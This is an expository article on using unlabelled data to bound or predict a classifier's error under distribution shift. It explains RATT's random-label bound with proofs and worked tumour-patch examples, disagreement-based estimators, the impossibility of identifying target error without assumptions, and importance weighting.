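# Using Unlabelled Data to Bound or Predict a Classifier's Error on New Distributions: RATT and Its Successors

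## What is known, and what must be estimated, when labels are missing?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually measure its error rate on examples that people have labelled with the correct class. Once the classifier is in use, the inputs may change, and nobody has labelled the new ones. Some machine learning research tries to bound or predict the error on these new inputs, mostly by comparing the predictions that different classifiers make on them.

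In one medical example, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers to detect breast-cancer tissue in small patches of lymph-node slides. The example comes from *WILDS* (2020), their benchmark of ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. The training data were 302,436 patches from three hospitals, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which uses the same dataset. The test data were 33,560 further patches from the same slides and 85,054 patches from a different hospital. The classifiers misclassified 6.8% of the new patches from the original hospitals and 29.7% of those from the other hospital.

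A loss of 23 points is not typical, because Koh and colleagues built their benchmark only from datasets with large drops. They also warn that this kind of comparison can overstate the effect of the move, since the patches at the new hospital may be harder for any classifier. The 29.7% error is still what matters to someone deciding whether to use the classifier there.

Koh and colleagues could compute that number only because pathologists had annotated the new hospital's slides. Without the annotations, the hospital would have the classifier, held-out labelled data from the original hospitals, and unlabelled patches from its own slides. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) set up the problem this way in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They keep the classifier fixed and aim to estimate its error on the new data.

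### Terms

The *source distribution* is where the labelled training and validation data come from, in this case patches from the three original hospitals. The *target distribution* is the one on which we want to know the error but have only unlabelled inputs, in this case patches from the new hospital. *Error* is the fraction of inputs from a given distribution that a classifier labels wrongly. The tumour classifiers had a source error of 6.8% and a target error of 29.7%. Accuracy is one minus error. The *disagreement rate* of two classifiers is the fraction of inputs on which they predict different labels, so it can be measured without a pathologist labelling any patches. If two tumour classifiers differ on 50 of 1,000 patches, their disagreement rate is 5%.

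Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. For instance, a new hospital may stain its slides darker, but a pathologist would still give any particular patch the same label. Something like this probably happened in the tumour data. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes most of the variation between hospitals in similar datasets to staining. A change in class frequencies cannot explain the drop, because the training and test sets all hold equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses the term much more broadly, for any shift that leaves the list of classes unchanged.

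Under *label shift*, the classes become more or less common while the inputs within each class stay the same. This alone can change the error. Suppose a pneumonia classifier misses 20% of the sick patients and raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy ones. Where 1.2% of patients have pneumonia, its error is about 5.2%. Where 34.2% have it, the error is about 10.1%, although the error rates for sick and healthy patients haven't changed.

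Those two prevalences come from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which found them in chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The shift between the two was not a pure label shift. A neural network could tell from the image alone which hospital system a radiograph came from, with over 99.9% accuracy for both. If only the prevalence had changed, sick patients' radiographs would have looked alike at both places, as would healthy patients', and the network could not have identified the hospital system so accurately. Pneumonia detection was significantly worse outside the training hospitals in three of five comparisons. Real shifts are often mixtures, and *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes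 the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

Many classifiers attach a probability to each prediction. A classifier is *calibrated* if the predictions it makes with probability p are right a fraction p of the time. For example, of 100 patches that it labels with 90% confidence, about 90 should have that label. Calibration is a property of averages, so a classifier that gave every patch a 50% chance of tumour would be calibrated on a balanced dataset, even though its probabilities would not help tell tumour patches from others. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the probability must be correct for each input.

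If a classifier stayed calibrated on the target distribution, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, so we could estimate accuracy without labels. But calibration often fails when the distribution changes. Zech and colleagues report calibration slopes, which compare the rise in observed risk with the rise in predicted risk and should be close to 1. The slope was 0.047 for a network trained on Mount Sinai data and tested on NIH data, and 10.4 for one trained on NIH data and tested on Mount Sinai data.

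### What a labelled holdout set guarantees

On the source distribution the error is easy to bound. Take n labelled examples, drawn independently from that distribution, that played no part in training or choosing the classifier. Score each example 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The average score is the measured error, and the expected value of each score is the true source error. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For scores between 0 and 1 it reads:

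P(true source error ≥ measured error + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Let δ be the probability of failure that one is willing to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin to add to the measured error:

t = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 5,000 examples and 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is 4.605. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives t = 0.0215, or 2.15 percentage points. A classifier that errs on 340 of the 5,000 examples (6.8%) therefore has a source error of at most 8.95%. The 99% refers to the draw of the holdout set, so the true error would exceed the bound in at most one draw in a hundred.

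The calculation applies to a classifier of any type or size, as long as the classifier is fixed beforehand. A developer who picks the best of 100 classifiers on the same holdout set has to divide δ by 100, which widens the margin to about 3.0 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. For low error rates, Hoeffding's inequality is looser than it needs to be, and an exact binomial calculation would put the bound in this example at about 7.7%. Langford (2005) argued in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* that researchers should routinely report such a test set bound with their results.

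None of this applies to the new hospital. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but the expected value in it is the source error, so collecting more source examples narrows the margin around the source error without changing the difference between the source and target errors. For classifiers like those of Koh and colleagues, the holdout set would support a bound of about 9%, while the error at the new hospital was nearly 30%.

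The direct remedy is to label some target data. Labelling about 920 random patches from the new hospital would bound the error there to within five points of the measured value, again at 99% confidence, whatever the type of shift. Garg and colleagues object that new labels are too expensive and slow to collect, especially where the target distribution keeps changing and labelling has to be repeated. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled target sample with a model's predictions on many unlabelled inputs. The labelled sample corrects the bias in the predictions, so the resulting average is correct in expectation however poor the model is. Without any target labels, this correction is impossible, and an assumption about the shift has to replace it. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets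 under Distribution Shift* (2026), which deals with a related problem, recommends stating that assumption, checking whether the data then determine the answer, and collecting target labels if they do not.

### Bounds and estimates

An *error bound* is a number that the true error does not exceed, with a stated probability and under stated assumptions. An *error estimate* is a prediction of the error that may be too high or too low. Researchers test both kinds of method on many shifts for which they have labels, using two measures. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between predicted and true error. *Coverage* is the fraction of cases in which the true error does not exceed the predicted error.

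Suppose that the true errors at three hospitals are 10%, 20% and 30%, and that a method predicts 12%, 15% and 30%. Its mean absolute error is 2.3 points, and its coverage is two thirds because its prediction for the second hospital is below the true error. A method that always predicted 100% would have perfect coverage but a mean absolute error of 80 points. A bound of 100% is called *vacuous* because it holds for every classifier and so gives no information about any particular one.

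The two aims conflict in practice. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) compared several methods on shifts from 11 image datasets. On classifiers trained in the ordinary way, Average Thresholded Confidence, an estimate based on how confident the classifier is in each prediction, had a mean absolute error of 6.7 points and a coverage of 30%. An estimate that missed equally often on either side would have a coverage of about 50%, so 30% suggests that the method tends to underestimate error, which is the more harmful mistake for a hospital. The most cautious version of the paper's own bound had a coverage of 100%, but its mean absolute error was 28.1 points.

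Coverage in an experiment is how often a bound held over the shifts tested. High coverage does not guarantee that the bound will hold at a new hospital, where the shift may be unlike any of those.

### What disagreement reveals on its own

Anyone can measure a disagreement rate on the target distribution, so it is natural to ask how much it reveals about error. Rosenfeld and Garg treat error as a disagreement rate too, namely the rate at which a classifier disagrees with the true labels. Disagreement rates obey the triangle inequality, as distances do. Wherever classifiers A and B predict different labels, at least one of them must be wrong, and so:

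disagreement(A, B) ≤ error(A) + error(B)

Two classifiers that both have error e may disagree on anything from none of the inputs to a fraction 2e of them (or all of them, if 2e exceeds 1). For example, if each classifier makes 100 mistakes on the same 1,000 patches, they never disagree when they mislabel the same 100 patches, and they disagree on 200 when their mistakes don't overlap.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the two classifiers' average error, but no upper bound. If they disagree on 20% of inputs, their average error is at least 10%. Two copies of the same classifier never disagree, however high their error, so a disagreement rate of zero is compatible with any error. In the tumour example, two classifiers with an error of 6.8% each can disagree on up to 13.6% of patches, and two with an error of 29.7% each on up to 59.4%, so a hospital that observed 10% disagreement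 could not tell which pair it had.

When there are only two classes, exactly one classifier is wrong wherever the two disagree, and the missing quantity can be written down:

average error = ½ × disagreement rate + fraction of inputs on which both are wrong

The unlabelled data give the disagreement rate, but not the fraction of shared mistakes. That fraction may well be large for classifiers trained on the same data, since they may rely on the same misleading features.

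Disagreement is far more informative if one of the classifiers is known to be good. By the same triangle inequality, A's error differs from the disagreement rate by at most B's error. If B were wrong on at most 3% of target inputs, a disagreement rate of 10% would place A's error between 7% and 13%. But bounding B's target error poses the same problem as bounding A's.

The methods in the table below use different assumptions to make up for the missing labels. The critic method trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it on target data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) discusses this method and a related test for harmful shifts, which produces an alarm instead of a number like the other methods.

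| Method | Data required | Result | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATT (Randomly Assign, Train and Track) | Labelled source data; unlabelled source inputs with random labels | Bound on source error only | The unlabelled inputs come from the source distribution, and training meets a further condition |
| Generalization Disagreement Equality | Unlabelled inputs; two runs of one training procedure | Estimate | The training runs, averaged together, are calibrated on the distribution in question |
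| Agreement-on-the-line | Labelled source data; unlabelled target inputs; many models | Estimate | Agreement and accuracy follow nearly the same line |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | Labelled source data; unlabelled target inputs | Estimate | A confidence threshold set on source data still works on target data |
| Critic | Labelled source data; unlabelled target inputs | Bound on target error | The critic finds a gap at least as large as the true gap between target and source error |
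| Harmful-shift test | Labelled source data; unlabelled target inputs | Alarm | Harmful shifts leave more room for disagreement among classifiers that fit the source data |
| Agreement among several models | Unlabelled inputs; several classifiers | Estimate | The models do not share too many mistakes |

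## How does RATT use random labels to bound a classifier's error?

RATT bounds a classifier's error on the source distribution only. A labelled holdout set gives a tighter bound, but the classifier cannot learn from its examples. *RATT* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) adds that the holdout guarantee weakens each time a developer reuses the set. The method keeps all the labelled data for training, assigns random labels to unlabelled inputs, and uses those inputs to bound the error.

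A random label has nothing to do with its input, so a classifier can match it only by chance or by memorising it. If a classifier trained on genuine and random labels together fits the genuine ones well but matches the random ones no more often than chance, it has learned a pattern that holds across examples and should do well on new examples from the same distribution.

### The procedure

Take a developer who has 50,000 labelled tissue patches from three hospitals and 10,000 unlabelled patches from the same hospitals. The steps follow the method's full name, Randomly Assign, Train and Track:

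1. For each unlabelled patch, toss a fair coin and label the patch "tumour" or "normal" accordingly.
2. Mix these patches with the labelled ones and train on all 60,000 in the usual way. The training procedure gets no hint as to which labels are random.
3. Measure the trained classifier's error on each part of the training data. The *clean error* is its error on the 50,000 patches with genuine labels. The *random-label error* is the fraction of the 10,000 coin-toss labels that it fails to match.

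The bound combines these two numbers. It applies only to the classifier trained on the mixed data, so a developer who then retrains on the clean data alone has no guarantee for the new classifier. The guarantee also requires the unlabelled inputs to come from the same distribution as the clean data.

### The theorem for two classes

The first theorem in *RATT* covers classifiers that a developer finds by *empirical risk minimisation*, which means choosing, from a fixed set of candidates, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Let n be the number of clean points, m the number of randomly labelled points and δ the acceptable probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ:

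true error ≤ clean error + 1 − 2 × (random-label error) + (√2 × (random-label error) + 2 + m/(2n)) × √( ln(4/δ) / m )

The *main terms* are the clean error plus 1 minus twice the random-label error. The rest is the *sampling term*, which accounts for chance variation in the sampled data and shrinks as m grows. The formula doesn't include the size of the candidate set. This matters for neural networks, whose candidate sets are enormous.

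### Why it holds

About half of the coin tosses produce the correct label by chance, and the rest produce a wrong label, which creates *mislabelled points*. The developer cannot tell which points are mislabelled, but the proof treats the two groups separately.

The first step shows that the trained classifier, f, matches the labels of the mislabelled training points at least as well as those of unseen mislabelled points, apart from sampling luck. For any candidate classifier h, let M(h) be its error on the mislabelled training points and U(h) its expected error on unseen mislabelled points. Let w be the share of the training data that is mislabelled, and let C(h) be the number of mistakes h makes on the correctly labelled training points, divided by the size of the whole training set. The total training error of h is then C(h) + wM(h).

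Now let g be the candidate with the lowest value of C(g) + wU(g). This is the classifier that one would choose if the correctly labelled points stayed fixed and the mislabelled ones were replaced by their whole distribution. Nobody can compute g, but it exists, and it does not depend on which mislabelled points happened to turn up. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to it, as it does to a classifier fixed before anyone draws the holdout set, and M(g) exceeds U(g) by at most a small margin t. Three inequalities follow:

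C(f) + wM(f) ≤ C(g) + wM(g), because f makes the fewest training mistakes

C(g) + wM(g) ≤ C(g) + w(U(g) + t), by Hoeffding's inequality

C(g) + w(U(g) + t) ≤ C(f) + w(U(f) + t), because g minimises C + wU

Chaining them together and cancelling C(f) leaves M(f) ≤ U(f) + t.

The second step uses the fact that there are only two classes. A classifier fails to match a wrong label exactly when it predicts the right one, so U(f) equals one minus the true error. Substituting this into the first result gives:

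true error ≤ 1 − M(f) + t

The developer cannot measure M(f) without knowing which points are mislabelled. But about half of the randomly labelled points are mislabelled and the rest are correctly labelled, so the random-label error is roughly the average of M(f) and the error on the correctly labelled points. M(f) is therefore about twice the random-label error, minus the error on the correctly labelled points.

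We also can't tell which of the randomly labelled points have correct labels, but the classifier's error on them must be close to its error on the clean points. Both groups come from the same distribution and have correct labels, and the training procedure has no way to treat them differently. We can therefore use the clean error in place of the unknown one, which gives the main terms of the theorem.

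In the bracket of the sampling term, the first step contributes 1, the uneven split of the coin tosses contributes √2 times the random-label error, and using the clean points as a stand-in contributes 1 + m/(2n). Only the first step requires the classifier to make the fewest possible training mistakes. The later theorems keep the rest of the argument but justify that step differently.

### A worked example

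Suppose the tumour classifier has a clean error of 0.02 and a random-label error of 0.45, and the developer accepts a failure probability of 0.1. The main terms of the bound add up to 0.02 + 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.12.

For the sampling term, ln(4/0.1) is 3.689. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0192. The bracket is 0.636 + 2 + 0.1 = 2.736, and multiplying it by 0.0192 gives a sampling term of about 0.053. The bound on the true error is about 0.17.

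The same result is easier to see in counts. The classifier fails to match 4,500 of the 10,000 random labels. About 5,000 of those labels are correct, and at an error of 2% it fails to match about 100 of them. The other 4,400 mismatches are on the roughly 5,000 mislabelled patches, so it gives the true class for 88% of these despite having been trained on the wrong one. It should do at least as well on patches that had no wrong label in training, so its true error should be at most about 12%, before the allowance for sampling.

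The true error could be much lower than this bound, which counts the classifier's memorisation of some wrong labels as if it were error on new patches. A bound from a holdout set has no memorisation term. If the developer paid for genuine labels on the same 10,000 patches and kept them out of training, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 1.1 points over the measured error, compared with RATT's 5.3 points for sampling and 10 points for memorisation.

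Developers also tend to watch the two errors during training and stop when the bound is lowest. If they choose among 100 saved versions of the classifier, they need to divide δ by 100, just as with a reused holdout set, which raises the sampling term in this example from 5.3 to 7.9 points.

### More than two classes

With k classes, a random label is correct with probability 1/k. A classifier that ignores the random labels therefore has a random-label error of 1 − 1/k, or 90% for ten classes. The second step of the proof changes too. When the classifier is wrong about the true class, its answer may still differ from the random wrong label, and it matches that label only once in k − 1 times. So the error on unseen mislabelled points is one minus the true error divided by k − 1. Carrying this through the same steps gives the multiclass theorem in *RATT*:

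true error ≤ clean error + (k − 1) × (1 − (k/(k − 1)) × (random-label error)) + c × √( ln(4/δ) / (2m) )

where c is at most 2k + √k + m/(n√k).

The main terms simplify to (clean error) + (k − 1) − k × (random-label error). For ten classes, every point by which the random-label error falls below 90% adds ten points to the bound. If a classifier has a clean error of 1% and a random-label error of 88%, the main terms total 21%, even though it matches only 12% of the random labels, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The sampling term also grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes.

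### Comparison with Rademacher complexity

Statisticians had used random labels to bound error long before RATT. The *Rademacher complexity* of a set of candidate classifiers measures how well the set can fit pure noise. For two classes coded as +1 and −1, give random labels to a sample of inputs, find the candidate that matches them best, and calculate 1 minus twice its error. The complexity is the average of this quantity over many draws. It is close to 0 for a set that can do no better than guess and equals 1 for a set that can fit any labelling whatever. A standard bound reads:

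true error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Large neural networks can usually fit any labelling of their training set, so their complexity is about 1 and the bound is vacuous.

RATT has the same structure, but it uses how well the trained classifier fit the random labels while also learning the clean data, rather than the best fit any candidate could achieve on them. The trained classifier is one of the candidates, so it cannot fit the random labels better than the best of them. On average, 1 minus twice the random-label error is therefore at most the Rademacher complexity, and *RATT* states this as a proposition. The difference between the two is large for a network that could have memorised all the labels but did not.

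The comparison holds when complexity is measured on m points, where m is the number of random labels. The standard bound uses the complexity at n points, and complexity usually falls as the sample grows. With 50,000 clean examples and only 1,000 candidate classifiers, the standard bound is about 2 percentage points above the training error at δ = 0.1, while RATT's sampling term alone was 5.3 points in the worked example. RATT has the advantage when the candidate set is so rich that the standard bound is useless.

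### Linear models

Finding the candidate with the fewest training mistakes is computationally hard even for linear classifiers, and in practice developers minimise a smoother loss. Another theorem in *RATT* covers linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Its proof replaces the first step of the earlier one with an argument about leaving points out.

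For example, when a linear model is trained by ordinary least squares, its prediction at a training point is a weighted average of that point's label and the prediction of a model trained on all the other points. Training on a point can thus only pull the prediction towards its label. If the model trained without the point already matches the label, the model trained with it does too. The error on the mislabelled training points is therefore at most their *leave-one-out error*, which is the error when each of these points is predicted by a model trained without it.

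To connect the leave-one-out error with the error on unseen mislabelled points, the theorem requires *hypothesis stability*, which means that removing any one training point changes the expected error on a fresh point by at most β/(m + n) on average, where β is a constant. Stability alone would not justify trusting the training error, because it concerns only fresh points. For example, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is stable, since removing one example changes its answer for only a small fraction of inputs, but its training error is zero however badly it does on new data.

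The bound then has an additional term of order √( (1/m + β/(m + n)) / δ ), which depends on δ far more strongly than Hoeffding's margin does. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% multiplies this term by about 3.2, but would multiply the logarithmic term in the worked example by only about 1.3.

### The assumption for deep networks

Deep networks satisfy neither theorem as they stand. Gradient descent need not find the network with the fewest training mistakes, and nobody has proved the leave-one-out argument for networks of the kind that developers ordinarily train. *RATT* therefore assumes the conclusion of the first step:

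error on mislabelled training points ≤ error on unseen mislabelled points + c × √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

for some fixed constant c. In words, training on a set of wrong labels does not leave the network worse at matching them than at matching wrong labels it has never seen. Everything else in the proof goes through as before.

The assumption is plausible but unproven. Min, Ge and Tai (2022), in *Why the pseudo label based semi-supervised learning algorithm is effective?*, adopt it and argue that it holds in almost all scenarios because networks tend to overfit their training data. However, a training procedure that was given the information about which labels were random could break the assumption by learning to contradict those labels. The random-label error would then approach 100%, and the main terms of the two-class bound would add up to a negative number. Ordinary training doesn't have this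 information, and its loss rewards matching every label.

Checking the assumption for a given task requires knowing which of the random labels are wrong. Researchers can check it on a benchmark, where they have the true labels but withhold them from training. A developer whose extra data are unlabelled can't check it, and has to rely on the new task being similar to tasks where it has already been checked.

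### Early learning

The assumption makes the bound valid for deep networks, but the bound can still be too loose to be informative. The table shows the bound's main terms for five two-class classifiers.

| What the classifier has done | Clean error | Random-label error | Main terms of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the genuine labels and ignored the random ones | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Memorised a few wrong labels | 2% | 45% | 12% |
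| Memorised about half of the wrong labels | 1% | 25% | 51% |
| Fitted every training label | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Guessed at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Large networks trained for long enough fit all their training labels, including the random ones, which makes the bound vacuous. RATT is useful for them only because of *early learning*, the tendency of networks to fit true labels before wrong ones. Stopping training while the error is already low on the clean data but still high on the randomly labelled data gives a classifier with a low error bound.

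*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) helps to explain this tendency by analysing a two-layer network far wider than those in ordinary use. The analysis splits the gap between the network's outputs and the training labels into components that shrink at different rates. With step size η, each training step multiplies component i by (1 − ηλᵢ), where λᵢ depends only on how similar the inputs are to one another. After 50 steps, less than 1% of a component is left if ηλᵢ is 0.1, but about 95% is left if it is 0.001. Labels that follow a pattern in the inputs tend to lie mostly in the components that shrink quickly, while random labels spread evenly over all of them, so the network learns most of the pattern well before it has memorised the noise.

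Forouzesh and colleagues also show that a well-trained network can be slower to memorise a wrong label. They trained two copies of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One copy, trained with correct labels, reached a test accuracy of 95.36%. The other, trained with half the labels randomised, reached 58.35%. They then trained each copy on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The more accurate network took 99 steps to fit the label, and the less accurate one took 2.

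Min and colleagues measured how far apart the clean and random-label errors can get. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two and gave random labels to 60,000 of 200,000 training images. The clean error of their ten-layer network fell to about 4.7% while the random-label error stayed above 47.9%, so the main terms come to 8.9%. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the errors were 2.4% and 49.1%, and the main terms about 4.2%. These results probably overstate somewhat how well the network separates the two errors. The 200,000 images were crops and other variants of only 50,000 photographs, so variants of one photograph may have carried conflicting labels, which are harder to memorise than one wrong label on one picture. The sampling term also requires independent draws, and variants of the same photograph are not independent.

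Early learning can fail to produce a useful bound even when the network is accurate. With 10% of the training labels randomised, Forouzesh and colleagues found networks that had memorised every wrong label and still had high test accuracy. For a network that fits all its random labels, RATT's main terms would total at least 100%, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a classifier is bad.

### How tight the bound was in practice

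Garg and colleagues tested RATT on image and text classification. In one task, the classifier had to sort IMDb film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier was BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text, which they trained further on the reviews. RATT gave an upper bound of 20.2% on the error, and the true error was 11.96%, a gap of about 8 points. The bound appears to include the sampling term, as the paper's other two-class results do. Classical bounds are uninformative for a network of BERT's size, whereas this one gives a useful guarantee, provided that the deep-learning assumption holds.

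*RATT* also gives a table of predicted and true accuracies for ten-class classification on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The predicted accuracies are estimates rather than the guarantees the theorem provides, because they include only the main terms and omit the sampling term, as the paper discloses. At the sample size used and with δ = 0.1, subtracting that term lowers each prediction by 30.7 percentage points, so even a classifier with a predicted accuracy of 100% would have a guaranteed accuracy of only 69.3%.

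They have some merit as estimates. Much of the 30.7 points comes from the worst-case constants in the proof. If a classifier ignores 10,000 random labels in ten classes, chance moves its random-label error by about 0.3 points either way, which becomes about 3 points in the main terms after multiplying by ten. A tighter proof might remove part of the difference.

More unlabelled data would also help, but slowly. With 50,000 clean images, cutting the sampling term to 5 points would take about half a million random labels under the formula. The network would then train on ten random labels for each genuine one, and early learning may not occur at that ratio. The analysis by Min and colleagues, for example, assumes that random labels are in the minority. The method therefore suits tasks with few classes and plenty of labelled data, where a developer could often set aside a holdout set as well.

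### Work that builds on RATT

Forouzesh and colleagues present their method as a complement to RATT for cases where the developer's original labels contain an unknown number of errors. RATT's proof needs a clean set to stand in for the correctly labelled random points, and in these cases no one knows which part of the data is clean.

Their method keeps the random labels out of the main training. At regular intervals they copy the network and give the copy one training step on a small batch of inputs with random labels. They record how much the loss on that batch falls, discard the copy, and continue training the original. The average fall in loss so far is the network's *susceptibility*. A high value means the network fits arbitrary labels easily.

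On CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomised, a network's susceptibility had a correlation of 0.884 with the share of wrong training labels it had memorised. A network that always gives the same answer also has low susceptibility, so Forouzesh and colleagues looked for networks that combined low susceptibility with high training accuracy. These had an average test accuracy of 76%, compared with 70.6% for networks with high training accuracy and high susceptibility. On Clothing-1M, a dataset of a million pictures with labels taken from the accompanying text, the averages were 61.8% and 57.9%.

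These results support the intuition behind RATT with many more networks and with naturally occurring label errors, but they don't test the bound itself. Susceptibility ranks networks, which is what a developer needs when choosing among them, but it doesn't give an upper bound on a network's error.

Min and colleagues use RATT's multiclass theorem to analyse *pseudo-labelling*, in which one model labels a large unlabelled dataset and a second model trains on those labels. They relabel a small part of the pseudo-labelled data at random and apply the theorem to bound the second model's error. If the first model's error is low enough, then as the amount of unlabelled data grows, this bound approaches the bound for a model trained on the same data with true labels. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the limit on the first model's error was about 23%, and its actual error was 18.3%.

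This argument applies the theorem where its assumptions don't hold. Min and colleagues treat the points that the first model labelled correctly as the clean data, but those points are not a random sample from the source distribution, because they are the ones that were easy for the first model. The error on them may be well below the error on a typical correctly labelled point, so they can't stand in for the correctly labelled half of the randomly labelled points. The first model's mistakes are also systematic rather than random, and a second network of similar design may learn them as easily as the correct labels.

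## Can error on a new distribution be known without assumptions?

Error on a new distribution cannot be known without assumptions, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Unlabelled data show which inputs occur in the new distribution but not how the labels relate to them, so any estimate of the error must rely on an assumption about that relation. RATT also needs such an assumption, as one step of its proof shows.

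### Where RATT's proof breaks

Suppose a developer labels 10,000 patches from the new hospital by coin toss and trains a classifier on these and 50,000 labelled patches from the original hospitals. The classifier has a clean error of 2% and a random-label error of 50%. The main terms of RATT's bound then add up to 2%, but the classifier could still be wrong on every patch from the new hospital.

Any fixed classifier fails to match about half of all coin-toss labels, however good or bad it is. Let e be its target error. The classifier fails to match a fraction e of the labels that happen to be correct and a fraction 1 − e of the wrong ones. Each kind makes up about half of the labels, so the random-label error is the average of the two:

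½ × e + ½ × (1 − e) = ½

The target error cancels out. The same happens with a trained classifier that has ignored the random labels.

Most of RATT's two-class proof still works for target patches. Apart from sampling error, it gives:

target error ≤ 1 − 2 × (random-label error) + (error on the correctly labelled target points)

*RATT* next replaces the last term with the clean error. This step fails here because it requires both groups of points to come from the same distribution, and patches from different hospitals do not. If the clean error is 2% at the original hospitals, the error on the correctly labelled patches from the new hospital could still be 30% or 100%. Without the replacement, the inequality bounds the unknown target error by another unknown error on target data.

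### The general result

In their 2022 paper on predicting accuracy after a shift, Garg and colleagues proved that every method faces this difficulty. They suppose that we know the full source distribution, including its labels, and the full distribution of target inputs. Only the *target conditional*, the probability of each class given each input on the target distribution, is unknown. A quantity is *identifiable* if only one value is consistent with what is known and assumed. They show that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the target conditional is.

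One direction is simple, because if only one target conditional is possible, we can calculate how often the classifier is wrong at each input and average this over the target inputs.

For the other direction, suppose that two different conditionals, P and Q, both fit everything known. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that, wherever P and Q differ, predicts the class that P makes less probable than Q does. At each of these inputs it is wrong more often under P than under Q, and at all other inputs its error is the same under both. Its target error is therefore higher if P is the truth. A method that estimates error receives the same data in both cases and has to give the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

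Another way to see why estimating every classifier's error is so hard is to compare two classifiers that differ only on one kind of patch, which one classifies as tumour and the other as normal. The one with the lower target error is right about most of those patches. A method that could estimate any classifier's target error could therefore be used to find the more common class for every kind of input without any target labels.

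*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) considers source and target inputs with identical distributions. The labels could still relate to the target inputs in any way, so performance could change with no sign of it in the inputs.

### One set of observations, two errors

The classifier in the proof is contrived, but the same thing happens with ordinary ones. Let the input x be the result of a medical test, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and let y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The classifier predicts y = x. On the source distribution, half of the patients have the disease. The test is positive for 90% of patients with the disease and 30% of healthy patients, so 60% of source inputs are 1 and the source error is 20%. On the target distribution, 84% of inputs are 1.

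Under covariate shift, the probability of disease given each test result stays the same. Among source patients, 25% of those who test positive are healthy, and 12.5% of those who test negative have the disease. The target error is therefore 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 0.23.

Under label shift, the test is still positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, but the share of sick patients, q, has changed. Since 84% of target patients test positive, 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.84, which gives q = 0.9. The target error is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12.

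The same observations thus imply that the error has either risen from 20% to 23% or fallen to 12%, depending on the assumption. The table shows how 1,000 patients would be redistributed under each one.

| Test result and true state | Classifier | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, sick | Right | 450 | 630 | 810 |
| Positive, healthy | Wrong | 150 | 210 | 30 |
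| Negative, sick | Wrong | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| Negative, healthy | Right | 350 | 140 | 70 |

Both target columns contain 840 positive and 160 negative results, which is all we can observe without labels. If neither assumption holds, the error could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Knowledge of the subject may favour one assumption. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, note that assuming label shift is reasonable where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. The data can also sometimes rule label shift out. In this example, label shift can only produce between 30% and 90% positive results, so a share of 95% in the target data would refute it, whereas covariate shift could explain any share.

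### Importance weighting

The table's target columns come from *importance weighting*, which estimates target error from labelled source examples by counting some of them more than others. Under covariate shift, the weight of an example is how much more common its input is on the target distribution:

target error = average over source examples of (target probability of x / source probability of x) × (1 if the classifier is wrong, otherwise 0)

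In the example, each positive result has a weight of 0.84/0.6 = 1.4, and each negative result has a weight of 0.16/0.4 = 0.4. The 150 mistakes on positive results therefore count as 210, and the 50 on negative results count as 20, so the estimated error is 230 in 1,000.

Under label shift, the weight depends on the class instead. Sick patients have a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and healthy patients have a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the same mistakes count as 90 for sick patients and 30 for healthy ones.

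Label-shift weights need the target class shares, which nobody observes. With two classes, a developer can work them out from the classifier's own predictions, as in the equation for q above:

q = (share predicted positive − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The denominator in the example is 0.6, so an error of one percentage point in the share predicted positive causes an error of about 1.7 points in q. If a classifier gave positive predictions equally often to sick and healthy patients, the denominator would be zero and the predictions would contain no information about q.

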